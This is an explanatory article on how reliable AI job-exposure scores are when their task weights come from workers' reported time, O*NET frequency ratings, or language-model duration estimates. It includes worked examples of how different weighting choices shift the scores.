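# How reliable are estimates of job exposure to AI that rest on workers' reports of their time?

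## What an exposure score is and where working time enters it

An exposure score estimates how much of an occupation's work artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up. Economists published early versions in the 2010s, and many more appeared after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) notes that the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum use such estimates to describe which workers AI may affect.

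Most of these scores treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, an approach that David Autor and colleagues popularised in economics with a 2003 paper. A new technology changes how long particular tasks take, or who does them, and rarely takes over a whole job at once. To add up these effects across an occupation, a researcher must decide how much each task counts. Time is the natural measure, since a task that fills half the week ought to matter more than one that fills ten minutes. But according to *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), public datasets do not report how long American workers spend on each of their tasks, and the government's survey of how Americans spend their days is too coarse to fill the gap. Researchers therefore rely on what workers say about their own jobs, have a language model estimate the times, or leave time out.

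### Three inputs and a formula

A score needs a list of tasks, a label for each task and a weight for each task. The list usually comes from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which holds nearly 19,000 task descriptions. The task label, written *a*, records whether or how far AI could speed the task up, on a scale from 0 to 1. The task weight, written *s*, is the fraction of the job that the task makes up, and the weights within an occupation sum to one. The exposure score *A* is the weighted average of the labels:

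A = Σ s·a

Suppose a receptionist at a medical clinic has only three tasks, and each task's weight is its time share, the fraction of working time spent on it.

| Task | Time share (s) | Task label (a) | s × a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greet and help patients | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Update patient records | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Write letters to patients | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Whole job | 1.0 | | 0.35 |

The receptionist's score is 0.35. If the researcher had known nothing about time and given each task a weight of one third, the score would have been 0.5 for the same job and the same technology.

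### The labelling rule of 2023

The best-known rule for choosing labels is the one that Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, wrote for large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A task is exposed, on their definition, if access to such a model, or to software that runs on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half. Quality must not suffer, which they take to mean that whoever receives the output would not notice or care that a model had helped. Raters sort tasks into four classes:

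- E0, no exposure: the model saves less than half the time, or makes the output worse. Repairing faulty products after an inspection falls here, because most of it needs hands.
- E1, direct exposure: a chat window alone is enough to halve the time. Translating a text or summarising a medium-length document would qualify.
- E2, exposure through further software: the model alone is not enough, but one can easily imagine a program around it that would be, such as a tool that searches a company's own files.
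- E3, exposure through images: the time saving depends on a system that can also read and create pictures. Eloundou and colleagues merge this class with E2 in all their analyses.

In the main measure of *GPTs are GPTs*, called beta, an E1 task counts as 1, an E2 or E3 task as 0.5, and an E0 task as 0. The half credit reflects the extra investment needed before the time saving becomes real. The paper also reports a lower bound that ignores software nobody has yet built and an upper bound that gives it full credit. These bounds are very far apart. The 2024 journal version puts the share of jobs with over half their tasks affected at 1.8% for models with simple interfaces, and at just over 46% when current and likely future software is included. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit unbuilt software deserves. That seems right, although data can show whether that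 software has since been built.

The 50% threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, as Eloundou and colleagues concede. They chose it because raters would find it easy to interpret and because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates. It makes each judgement all-or-nothing. A task that a chatbot could shorten by 45% counts as unexposed, and one that it could shorten by 90% counts the same as one it could shorten by 50%. So even with perfect time shares, a score of 0.35 does not mean that AI would save 35% of the working week. For the receptionist, halving the time spent on letters would free 10% of the week, and software that halved the time spent on patient records would free another 15%, for a total of 25%.

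Human raters and an early version of GPT-4 applied the rule to the then-current O\*NET task list. From their scores, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that around 80% of US workers could see at least 10% of their tasks affected, and that about 19% could see at least half affected. The raters had to imagine a model that could take in 2,000 words at a time and had no information from the past year unless the user supplied it. Models passed both limits long ago. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes the scores as fixed snapshots that policy studies still use, often without the cautions in the original paper.

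They are still heavily used. In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) made them one of five sources for its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, an official ranking of occupations. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, a November 2026 study of working conditions, combines the 2023 GPT-4 ratings with an August 2026 release of O\*NET.

### Exposure, adoption, automation and job loss

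Exposure describes what AI could do. Adoption is whether anyone uses it for a task, and automation is whether it does the task in the worker's place. Job loss also depends on costs, wages and demand. Eloundou and colleagues' definition of exposure does not distinguish technology that helps workers from technology that displaces them, and they do not forecast when firms will adopt AI.

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared the 2023 labels with records of what people were using Claude for and found a gap between exposure and adoption. Eloundou and colleagues rate the task of authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had never seen Claude do it. Across computing and mathematical occupations, the 2023 labels imply that language models could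 reach 94% of the work, while the Claude records showed coverage of 33%. Neither figure corrects the other, because they measure different things. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) distinguishes use, which is what workers are doing, from theoretical exposure, which is what they could be doing. One company's records also miss whatever people do with other products.

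A high score also does not imply that jobs will disappear. The International Labour Organization (ILO) notes in *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) that productivity gains may lower costs and so expand demand, which in the past has contributed to net job growth even as machines took over tasks. BLS warns that its categories do not forecast employment, wages or productivity, or estimate how likely adoption or replacement is. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main exposure measures and similarly concludes that they assess whether automating a task is feasible, but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether and how fast it happens.

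### Many scores contain no measured time

The weights in published exposure scores are often not time shares. Eloundou and colleagues, for example, use O\*NET's distinction between "core" and "supplemental" tasks and give core tasks twice the weight. A task is core if at least 67% of the workers surveyed call it relevant to their job and its average importance rating is at least 3 out of 5, regardless of how much time workers spend on it. The 2:1 ratio has since become something of a convention. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) adopts it, citing its use in earlier literature.

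Other scores use the importance ratings themselves. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) weights each task by its rating, but the resulting occupation scores correlate at 0.9995 with scores that ignore the ratings, probably because a five-point scale leaves little room for tasks to differ. A task rated 5 counts only two-thirds more than a task rated 3, even if it takes twenty times as long. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft widen the differences by raising 2 to the power of the rating and multiplying by the share of workers who call the task relevant. If the two tasks are equally relevant, the one rated 5 then counts four times as much. The researchers describe the result as a proxy for how much of a job each activity makes up, but they based the formula on their intuition about the scale, not on any record of time.

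A task's importance can be a poor guide to how much time it takes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of barbers, who rate both cutting hair and sterilising instruments as highly important, though they surely spend far longer cutting hair. A professor may spend hours on e-mail that hardly matters to the job. Eloundou and colleagues remark that leaving out the relative importance of tasks produces curious results, such as a fairly high score for barbers, yet their findings did not change significantly when they reran one set of analyses with the importance ratings. Better importance ratings would not necessarily have helped, since the barbers' score seems odd mostly because of how they spend their time.

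The widely quoted exposure figures from 2023 are shares of tasks, which may differ greatly from shares of working time. For massage therapists, 44% of tasks are exposed under the 2:1 weighting, including keeping treatment records and drawing up treatment plans. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that the exposed tasks take only 16% of working time, though that figure rests on time shares that are themselves estimates, partly from a language model.

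Errors in reported time do not affect scores that leave time out, but those scores still depend on self-report, because relevance and importance also come from workers' survey answers.

### Three routes for reported time

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list ten earlier ways of combining tasks into occupations. Five do not try to measure time. Of the five that do, four start with data on how often workers do each task, and the fifth uses estimates from a language model. Surveys outside the O\*NET tradition ask about hours directly. Workers' reports of their time can affect the weights *s* in an exposure estimate, either directly as hours or indirectly through frequency answers. They can also affect the labels *a* through claims about time saved.

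Hours enter an exposure score directly when people report how long each activity took. In a pilot survey by Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), public sector workers kept diaries of their working days. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute compared the tasks in those diaries with the abilities of generative AI and averaged the time each activity took, according to a summary of the method by the Catalan digital-government agency AOC. They concluded that AI could support about 41% of public sector working time, as Werner (2025) reports in *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*. This figure is an actual share of working time, and its reliability depends on the diaries. A cheaper method is to ask workers for total hours. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) uses a survey in several countries that asked public employees for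 their average weekly hours and the time they spent on administrative tasks.

Researchers can estimate time shares indirectly from how often workers do each task. O\*NET asks workers for this frequency on a seven-step scale from yearly or less to hourly or more. Mouchel and colleagues weight their index with time shares converted from such answers. The conversion also requires task durations, which the workers don't report. Answering a phone call and carrying out a data analysis may both happen daily but take very different amounts of time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate these durations and also use weekly working hours from the Current Population Survey, a US household survey in which hours are self-reported too.

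Claims about time saved are clearest in *Generative AI is already widespread in the public sector* (2024), which describes a survey of British public service professionals. Respondents moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show what percentage of the working week went on bureaucracy and administration. Those who thought AI could reduce that time then moved another slider to show by how much. Someone who answers 40% and then 50% implies that AI could free a fifth of the week, and an error in either answer causes a proportional error in that estimate.

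The 2023 labels are also claims about time saved, but no one timed the work. They came from raters who were familiar with language models and mostly did not hold the jobs in question. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels would require people who work in each occupation or know it in depth. Such raters would probably understand the tasks better, but the labels would then depend on workers' own sense of how long tasks take and how much faster they could do them. The ILO warns that workers often misjudge what a technology can do, out of fear or unfamiliarity.

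### Reliability, validity and the available evidence

In everyday speech a "reliable" figure is one that can be trusted, but measurement specialists distinguish reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeat measurements agree, and valid if it captures what it claims to capture. If a nurse reports in both March and April that record-keeping takes ten hours a week, when a stopwatch would show six, the report is reliable but not valid. When answers are unsteady, with some nurses guessing too high and others too low, the average over many of them may still be close to the truth, but averaging does not remove an error they all share.

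Both properties matter for the finished score as well as for the reports that go into it. Mouchel and colleagues insist that researchers should argue for the validity of an exposure index rather than assume it. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* makes the related point that a score depends on the assumptions of whoever calculated it, including how they divided jobs into tasks. A score needs both current labels and accurate time weights. If a label from 2023 no longer describes what AI can do, accurate time shares will not correct it.

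Researchers can use four kinds of evidence to judge how well people report their working time. With recall questions, people state from memory how long or how often they did something. In a time diary, a person lists the activities of one day in order, with start and end times. The British public sector workers in *Working time in the public sector* (Nguyen, 2025) did this online for two 24-hour periods. In observation, a researcher watches people at work and times what they do. Telemetry consists of time-stamped records that software or devices make automatically while people work.

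## What the O\*NET survey asks workers, and what it leaves out

Many exposure scores take their weights from the survey behind O\*NET. The survey gives workers a list of tasks written for their occupation and asks three questions about each one, but it never asks how long a task takes.

| Question | Possible answers | What O\*NET publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Is the task part of your job? | Yes or no | The percentage who call it relevant |
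| How often do you do it? | Seven steps: once a year at most; more than once a year; more than once a month; more than once a week; every day; several times a day; at least once an hour | The percentage who chose each answer |
| How important is it? | 1 (not important) to 5 (extremely important) | The average rating |

Workers answer the frequency question only for tasks they say they do. Researchers get the answers from O\*NET's *Task Ratings* file, which has 165,780 rows, or nine for each of 18,420 tasks. Seven of the nine rows are for frequency, one is for relevance and one is for importance, and none records how long the task takes.

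A frequency answer records how often a worker does a task but not how long it takes. An accountant might spend a week closing the books each quarter and five minutes opening the post each working day. That adds up to about 160 hours a year for the books and about 20 for the post. Yet the accountant would choose the second-lowest of the seven frequency answers for closing the books and the third-highest for opening the post. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), an audit of the tasks that AI agents could automate or assist with, keeps only tasks that workers do more than monthly, so it would exclude the accountant's four weeks of closing the books.

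Weighting tasks by how long they take can change an occupation's exposure score considerably. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the usual core-and-supplemental weights with estimated time shares, the score for logistics analysts rose from 0.736 to 0.886, though the score for word processors and typists hardly changed.

The survey also asks workers how important each task is without telling them what importance means. O\*NET's *Work Activities Questionnaire* (2021), a companion form for experts on an occupation, defines each activity and gives examples of the skill levels it can require. For getting information, following a standard blueprint is near the bottom of the scale and studying international tax laws is near the top. But the importance scale has only its five labels. A nurse might reasonably rate both resuscitation and record-keeping extremely important, the first because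 a life depends on it and the second because it fills half the shift.

In *The O\*NET content model*, the sociologist Michael Handel found much of the database's wording vague or overly complex, with some content duplicated and some missing. He also called its scope and sampling impressive, and found that its ratings correlate with wages in generally sensible ways. That correlation supports using O\*NET to compare occupations, for instance to show that surgeons need more skill than cleaners. It is weak support for using the ratings to estimate how surgeons divide their time among tasks, because ratings could track pay very well and still be wrong about hours.

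O\*NET also uses the relevance and importance answers to decide which tasks are core, and Eloundou and colleagues count core tasks double. O\*NET's *Task Statements* describes core tasks as critical to the occupation, but the cut-offs are 67% for relevance and 3 for importance, with none for frequency. A task that everybody does for ten minutes a month can therefore be core, while one that fills the whole day for 60% of workers is supplemental.

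### Who answers, and how many

O\*NET samples workplaces first and then employees within them. According to its 2008 survey documents, each employee receives one of three questionnaires, on knowledge, work activities or working conditions, along with the task list for their occupation. Participation is voluntary. The survey staff never speak to employees, because O\*NET promises anonymity. According to O\*NET's *Summary of Response Rate Experience to Date* (2023), the staff rely on a contact person at the workplace and cannot answer an employee's questions, encourage a reply or follow up on a missing one. O\*NET gives this lack of direct contact as part of the reason its response rates are lower than those of compulsory surveys, and cites two BLS surveys of employers that reached 85% and 86%.

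Response rates have been falling among both workplaces and employees. O\*NET said in its request for federal clearance that it had responded by approaching more workplaces and relying more on occupation experts, whom it finds through bodies such as professional associations. Approaching more workplaces makes up the number of answers, but it doesn't make the people who reply more like those who don't. If the busiest workers ignore the questionnaire, sending out more copies will mostly add answers from less busy workers. O\*NET also reports some decline in experts' response rates, even though it pays them $40 in advance to complete more than one questionnaire, compared with $10 for employees.

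Replacing workers with experts also changes what the answers mean. Experts using the 2021 form were told to answer as if they were doing work typical of the occupation. A relevance of 67% means that about two-thirds of workers do the task if workers answered, but that two-thirds of experts consider it part of a typical job if experts answered. All the experts could consider a task typical even if many workers never do it.

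A rating can come from few people. In the sample rows that O\*NET uses to explain its task file, the tasks are those of survey researchers, rated by 26 respondents, all of them experts, and dated August 2025. If 18 of the 26 call a task relevant, its relevance is 69% and it can be core. If one of those 18 had answered differently, the figure would be 65%, the task would be supplemental, and its weight in many exposure scores would halve. Even if the 26 were a random sample of the occupation, a share near 67% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The ratings file gives standard errors and flags imprecise figures, so researchers could include this uncertainty in their scores.

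Handel describes O\*NET's samples as large and representative, while Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, call them small. These descriptions are compatible because the survey is large across all occupations, but an exposure score for one occupation, such as survey researchers, rests on the small set of answers about that occupation.

Meisenbacher and colleagues also complain that O\*NET updates its data infrequently, and they turn to job advertisements as a more current source. New releases of the database appear regularly, but each one updates only some of the occupations. Readers therefore have to judge the age of a rating by the date O\*NET attaches to it, not by the release number a study cites.

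### Tasks that are not on the list

Workers can rate only the tasks that O\*NET has listed. *TaskNet* (Wang, Haupt and colleagues, 2026), a working paper published in November by the National Bureau of Economic Research, started instead with workers' own descriptions of their jobs. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that an interview system collected accounts from 132 workers in six occupations, yielding 2,726 task reports, or about 21 per worker. The researchers used AI to help standardize the reports and merge them into 202 task statements. Analysts at the O\*NET Center accepted the statements, but they may not all have entered the public database. Another 318 people in the same occupations then rated the statements for relevance and importance.

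Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing description. O\*NET lists only 118 tasks for the six occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026). The new inventory also has gaps, since it matched just 75% of those 118. The other quarter may include tasks that hardly anyone does any more, but some tasks may not have come up in an average of 22 interviews per occupation.

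The researchers tested the lists on reports from workers whose accounts had not been used to build them. TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks in these reports and O\*NET covered 79%, so about a fifth of the tasks were missing from the official lists. The test probably favors TaskNet somewhat, because TaskNet's wording came from the same kind of source as the test reports. The gap was much smaller when the researchers compared both lists with employers' job postings, where TaskNet matched 72.5% of the activities and O\*NET matched 70.2%. Postings are also an incomplete record of a job, since employers write them to attract applicants. It seems safe to conclude that O\*NET misses a good deal of what workers say they do, but not that the shortfall is ten points in general. A fifth of reported tasks may also take up much more or much less than a fifth of working time.

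Exposure estimates moved in both directions when Wang and colleagues switched to the new lists. This can happen because the weights in a score must sum to one, so when a list leaves out a task, the formula in effect spreads that task's time over the others. The receptionist in the earlier example had three tasks and a score of 0.35. Suppose those tasks fill only four-fifths of the week, and the rest goes on something that O\*NET does not list. If AI cannot speed up the missing work at all, the correct score is 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28. If the missing work is fully exposed, it is 0.28 + 0.2 = 0.48. Better answers about the three listed tasks would not reveal the error.

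AI seems to account for few of the missing tasks. EconoTimes cites a research post in which Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models, attributed the creation or reshaping of five tasks to AI adoption. They include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material. Even if all five were among the 79 missing tasks, the other 74 would need another explanation, and many of those were probably part of the job all along. If so, surveying workers more often would not reveal them unless somebody also rewrote the task lists.

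TaskNet covers only six occupations, so it cannot show how large the gaps are in the other 900 or so. Its ratings also do not supply the missing durations, because the raters judged relevance and importance, as in O\*NET.

### Surveys that keep each worker's answers together

O\*NET publishes the answers about each task separately, so its ratings do not show how tasks combine in one person's job. Suppose that half of all receptionists write letters every day and half update records every day. The published percentages would be the same whether the same half did both tasks or each half did one. In the first case, nearly all the exposure would fall on half the receptionists, while in the second, every receptionist would have some.

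Britain's Skills and Employment Survey avoids this problem by recording a profile for each worker. It has interviewed a representative sample of people in paid work roughly every five years since the mid-1980s. In the 2017 and 2023–24 rounds, respondents rated the importance of up to 44 general activities, such as reading long reports, selling or carrying heavy objects. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, used these profiles to build an exposure score for individual jobs. They proceeded as follows:

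1. Commercial language models judged each of the 44 activities in each of 25 broad occupational groups, which makes 1,100 combinations. The models applied a version of the 2023 labelling rule with a lower threshold, a time saving of 25% beyond what existing tools provide.
2. For each combination, the models gave a probability for every exposure class instead of choosing one. An activity as broad as solving problems includes some parts that AI can speed up and others that it can't.
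3. The researchers turned each worker's importance ratings into weights, from 1 for essential through 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 to 0 for not at all important, and used them to combine the labels into a score for that worker's job.

Two people in the same occupation can therefore get different scores. Task profiles also vary across the survey. On the same scale from 0 to 1, management activities had an average importance of 0.26 in 2023–24, but a tenth of workers rated them at 0 and another tenth at 0.85 or more. For writing, the bottom tenth gave ratings of 0.17 or less and the top tenth gave ratings of 1. These figures cover all respondents, so some of the spread reflects differences between occupations, such as lorry drivers and solicitors.

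By this measure, 94% of British jobs had some exposure in 2023–24, but only 13% scored above 0.5 and none was fully exposed. Workers who scored one standard deviation higher were 12 percentage points more likely to report using AI. Once the researchers controlled for this score, earlier exposure measures added no statistically significant predictive power. This is good evidence that individual profiles contain information that occupational averages lose. But the same people described their tasks and their AI use in the same survey, so anyone inclined to make their job sound more sophisticated could have inflated both answers.

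The British weights are still not time shares. Workers can rate as many activities essential as they like, and the average respondent's ratings add up to the equivalent of nearly 26 essential activities, with a tenth of respondents reaching 35 or more. An extra hour on one task, however, has to come from another task or lengthen the week. The survey's designers also chose the 44 activities to measure demand for general skills, not to cover everything people do at work. Henseke and colleagues find that exposure rose after 2017 mainly because employment shifted towards exposed occupations, and that changes in tasks within occupations contributed little. But a fixed list of general activities would probably miss many changes in tasks. A lawyer who used to draft contracts and now checks AI drafts might give the same answers about writing and reading as before.

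### What employers report, and what an average hides

BLS gets its task descriptions from employers through the Occupational Requirements Survey, which it runs mainly to help the Social Security Administration make decisions about disability benefits. Interviewers pick a set of jobs at a workplace, ask the employer for the main purpose of each job, and then ask which tasks the job requires. Employers answer in their own words rather than choosing from a list. BLS economists Nicole Nestoriak and David Oh have worked to make these free-text answers usable for research. In their poster *Classifying Job Tasks Using a Sentence-Transformer Model*, they cite growing interest in the economic effects of AI as one reason for the work.

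Nestoriak and Oh (2025), in *What Makes Work from Home Work?*, used a language model to match employers' descriptions of tasks to O\*NET's. The descriptions were collected between 2018 and 2022 and contained 555,081 distinct pairs of an occupation and a task, each of which was matched to the most similar of 18,396 O\*NET tasks. In a sample of 230 matches checked by hand, about 84% were acceptable. Some 93% of the O\*NET tasks matched at least one employer description, which suggests that the official lists contain few tasks that nobody does. But only 40% of the matches paired a description with a task that O\*NET lists under the same occupation. That may mean that the list for an occupation misses tasks that O\*NET records under other occupations, or merely that people describe similar work in similar words.

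Employers and O\*NET's respondents agree fairly well on which activities belong to which occupation. Nestoriak and Oh grouped the tasks into 37 broad work activities and used employers' descriptions to estimate what share of workers in each occupation perform them. These shares correlate at about 0.7 with O\*NET's relevance and importance ratings. The two ratings correlate with each other at 0.976, so at this level of detail, asking how important an activity is adds almost nothing to asking whether people do it. This may be another reason importance weights change exposure scores so little.

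An open question lets employers mention tasks that O\*NET's lists omit, though they may also forget some tasks. The matching then removes part of this advantage, because it assigns a new task to the existing one it most resembles. Dropping the weakest matches would exclude only 4.3% of the descriptions. Employers can also describe what a job requires better than how the worker spends the day, and neither of the interviewers' opening questions is about time.

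The survey is more useful for showing how much jobs within an occupation differ. For each sampled job, BLS records whether the employer permits telework. Even in occupations where telework is common, only about two-thirds of jobs allow it, and Nestoriak and Oh find that tasks vary meaningfully between jobs in the same occupation. They suggest that employers weigh the costs and benefits of telework before arranging the work. Employers could reorganise jobs around AI in a similar way. Receptionists could then spend the day with patients at one firm and on records at another.

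A single score for an occupation hides differences among its workers. If half the receptionists in a country scored 0.1 and the other half 0.6, the occupation would score 0.35, although no receptionist had that score. A training programme for occupations scoring above 0.5 would exclude all receptionists, including the half who might need it.

Workers with similar tasks can also differ in whether they use AI at all. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) linked AI use to detailed occupations and tasks in a nationally representative American survey. Generative AI is used in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. Exposure scores explain some of the variation in use between occupations and tasks. Bick and colleagues conclude that who adopts AI may matter as much as which tasks it can help with.

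## Turning frequency answers into shares of working time

The time a task takes up in a year is the number of times a worker does it multiplied by how long it takes on each occasion. Its time share is that product divided by the total for every task in the job:

time share = (frequency × duration) ÷ (sum of frequency × duration over all tasks)

O\*NET's survey records how often workers do each task, but not how long it takes. Suppose a clerk logs a delivery once an hour, which takes two minutes, and writes a report twice a week, which takes four hours. Writing reports takes up more of the clerk's time, even though the clerk does it less often.

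| Task | Times a year | Duration | Hours a year | Share of occurrences | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log a delivery | 2,080 | 2 minutes | 69 | 95% | 14% |
| Write a report | 104 | 4 hours | 416 | 5% | 86% |

If AI could speed up only the logging, the combined exposure score for these two tasks would be 0.95 when weighted by frequency and 0.14 when weighted by time. If it could speed up only the reports, the scores would be 0.05 and 0.86. More careful answers from the clerk would not reduce these differences, since the frequencies in the example are already exact.

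Researchers have filled in the missing task durations by assuming them, by asking a language model for the hours, or by asking a language model which tasks take longer and calculating durations from its answers.

### Assuming the durations

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, assume that every task in an occupation takes equally long. They first turn each frequency answer into a number of occurrences a year:

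| Answer | Occurrences a year |
|---|---|
| Not part of the job | 0 |
| Once a year at most | 1 |
| More than once a year | 4 |
| More than once a month | 24 |
| More than once a week | 104 |
| Every day | 260 |
| Several times a day | 780 |
| At least once an hour | 2,080 |

They then average these numbers across all surveyed workers and divide each task's average by the total for the occupation. This calculation would assign 95% of the clerk's time to deliveries.

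The top answer on this scale counts for so much that a few workers who choose it can determine a task's average. If one worker in ten does a task hourly and the other nine do it a little more than monthly, the average is about 230 occurrences a year, close to the 260 for a task that every worker does daily.

The paper's worked example is farm labour contractors, who have seven tasks. Supervising the crew gets 24% of working time, paying wages 17.5% and handing out tools 7.3%. Directing and transporting workers to the fields gets the smallest share, 5.9%. If every task is assumed to take the same time whenever it is done, the more frequent task always gets the larger share, but it seems unlikely that contractors spend longer handing out tools than taking people to work.

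Bouquet and Sheffi also calculate how uncertain each share is, which earlier exposure studies had generally not done. O\*NET publishes a standard error for each percentage in its ratings, but not how the errors in different answers to the same question are related. The researchers fill in the missing relationships with the weakest set consistent with the published figures, and carry the uncertainty through to the shares. For paying wages, the standard error is 7.3 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 3% to 32% of the job. They drop 720 of 12,495 tasks, mostly because the estimates are unstable. The intervals account for chance in which workers answered the survey, but not for wrong answers or differences in task length.

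Bouquet and Sheffi test the equal-duration assumption by supposing that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. If non-routine tasks take twice as long, the original shares explain 86% of the variation in the adjusted shares. If they take five times as long, the figure falls to 56%. Bouquet and Sheffi conclude that frequency is the main signal, because task durations within a job are unlikely to differ by more than ten to one, whereas the frequency weights range from 1 to 2,080.

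That ten-to-one limit seems much too low. The clerk's report takes 120 times as long as logging a delivery, and both are ordinary tasks. The test also gives all non-routine tasks one duration and all routine tasks another, so it cannot detect the case that would distort the shares most, in which rare tasks are long and frequent tasks are short. The researchers acknowledge that their shares may undercount long, infrequent tasks and suggest correcting this with time-use data.

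A second test changes the numbers attached to the answers. Compressing the scale so that hourly counts 100 times as much as yearly, instead of 2,080 times, barely alters the shares (R² of 0.97, where 1 would mean a perfect match). Switching to a calendar of 365 working days alters them much more (R² of 0.67). The second result is puzzling because the 365-day numbers are between 1.4 and 1.5 times the standard ones for weekly and more frequent answers, and a common multiple cancels out when the shares are calculated. Bouquet and Sheffi attribute the difference to the numbers for monthly and weekly answers, but it is hard to see how those could have so large an effect. Even the compressed scale would give the clerk's deliveries 91% of the time.

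In 2022, ONS had instead assumed that rarer tasks take longer each time, when it used the same O\*NET answers to estimate how much time workers spend on environmental tasks. Its weights rise only from 0.02 for a yearly task to 0.16 for an hourly one, because a task done every hour may take five minutes while an annual report may take several days. These weights imply that doing a yearly task once takes 260 times as long as doing an hourly task once. They would give the clerk's deliveries two-thirds of the time, which is closer to the true 14% but still far off. ONS chose the weights after looking at typical tasks and running regressions, and calls them "fairly arbitrary". Bouquet and Sheffi cite this work as a precedent for assuming equal durations, although ONS assumed that durations differ.

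The choice affects scores in current use. Mouchel and colleagues took the weights for the exposure index they published in 2026 from Bouquet and Sheffi, and they describe those weights as approximating how people divide their working time. The approximation may be reasonable for jobs whose tasks are of similar length, but it would be badly wrong for the clerk. The O\*NET answers can't be used to tell the two kinds of job apart.

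### Asking a language model for the hours

Tamkin and McCrory (2025), in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, used estimates from Anthropic's model Claude instead of frequency answers. They gave Claude the list of O\*NET tasks for each occupation and asked how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each one. The prompt said that the total didn't matter because they would rescale the answers afterwards. For computer programmers, Claude estimated that writing and maintaining code takes 23% of the time and that analysing and rewriting programs takes 15%.

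This approach estimates the right quantity, the share of working time. A model trained on many descriptions of office life can probably account for reports taking longer than log entries. But nobody can inspect how it arrived at 23%, and rescaling hides impossible hours in the original answers. If the answers for one occupation added up to 80 hours a week, rescaling would halve each of them.

Tamkin and McCrory report two checks on Claude's estimates of how long a single piece of work takes. In one, they varied the wording of the question and found that the estimates agreed closely, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93. In the other, Claude estimated the time needed for 1,000 software tasks from their titles and descriptions, without seeing the code. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the times developers had tracked, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own advance estimates.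 That result provides little evidence about whether programmers spend 23% of the week writing code, since a model could judge the length of individual tasks well without knowing how many of them come up in a week.

Claude also overestimated how long short tasks take and underestimated long ones. If it makes the same mistake with weekly hours, its time shares will be too even, with too little time assigned to the tasks that take up most of a job. Tamkin and McCrory call the time allocations approximate and say they lack real-world data to validate Claude's estimates. Anthropic's March 2026 measure of observed exposure weights its task scores by the fraction of time spent on each task, and according to Mouchel and colleagues, those fractions are also Claude's estimates.

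### Ranking tasks and fitting them into a day

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first asked a language model how long each task takes on a single occasion. When they multiplied its answers by the O\*NET frequencies, the totals came to more hours than people work. They then asked the model only to compare how long tasks take. A model may correctly judge that a report takes longer than a log entry even if it is poor at estimating how many hours the report takes.

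Their method, which covers 876 occupations, has four steps:

1. They convert the frequency answers into occurrences per day. Hourly or more becomes 7, several times a day becomes 2 and daily becomes 1. Rarer answers become fractions, adjusted for the hours and weeks that people in the occupation report working.
2. They ask GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, which of two tasks takes longer on one occasion, for every pair of tasks in the occupation. They discard pairs that it calls equal or cannot decide, and pairs where it gives its answer a probability below 70%.
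3. They turn the remaining comparisons into a ranking from shortest to longest, based on how many comparisons each task wins.
4. They find durations that fit both the ranking and a seven-hour day. The eighth hour allows for breaks and for work that O\*NET does not list.

The fourth step is a linear program, a calculation that makes some quantity as large as possible while meeting a set of conditions. Here the quantity is the gap between the longest and shortest durations in the occupation:

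maximise: longest duration − shortest duration

subject to:
- frequency × duration, added up over all tasks, equals 7 hours
- each task lasts at least a fixed margin longer than the task ranked just below it
- no duration is negative

The conditions alone may not be enough to determine how long each task takes, as the clerk's job shows. Suppose the two tasks fill the whole seven-hour day, with seven deliveries and 0.4 of a report, and the model correctly ranks the report as longer. If the margin is tiny, logging a delivery could take between zero and 57 minutes, so deliveries could fill between 0% and 95% of the day. Maximising the gap gives the extreme solution of zero minutes per delivery and 17.5 hours per report.

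A real occupation has about 20 tasks, which leaves much less room, but the solution is similar. Where all the conditions can be met, the shortest task gets zero minutes, because any time spent on it would narrow the gap. Each longer task gets exactly one margin more than the task below it, except the longest, which gets whatever remains of the seven hours. The language model therefore determines the order of the tasks, but the differences between their times depend largely on the margin the researchers chose. Tasks that actually take two minutes, ten minutes and four hours could be assigned evenly spaced times.

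The conditions often cannot all be met. If an occupation had 20 tasks, each done once a day, and the margin were six minutes, the shortest allowed durations would run from 0 to 114 minutes and add up to 19 hours. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then remove the ranking conditions one task at a time, starting with the shortest, until a solution exists. They had to remove the conditions for one or more tasks in 64% of occupations.

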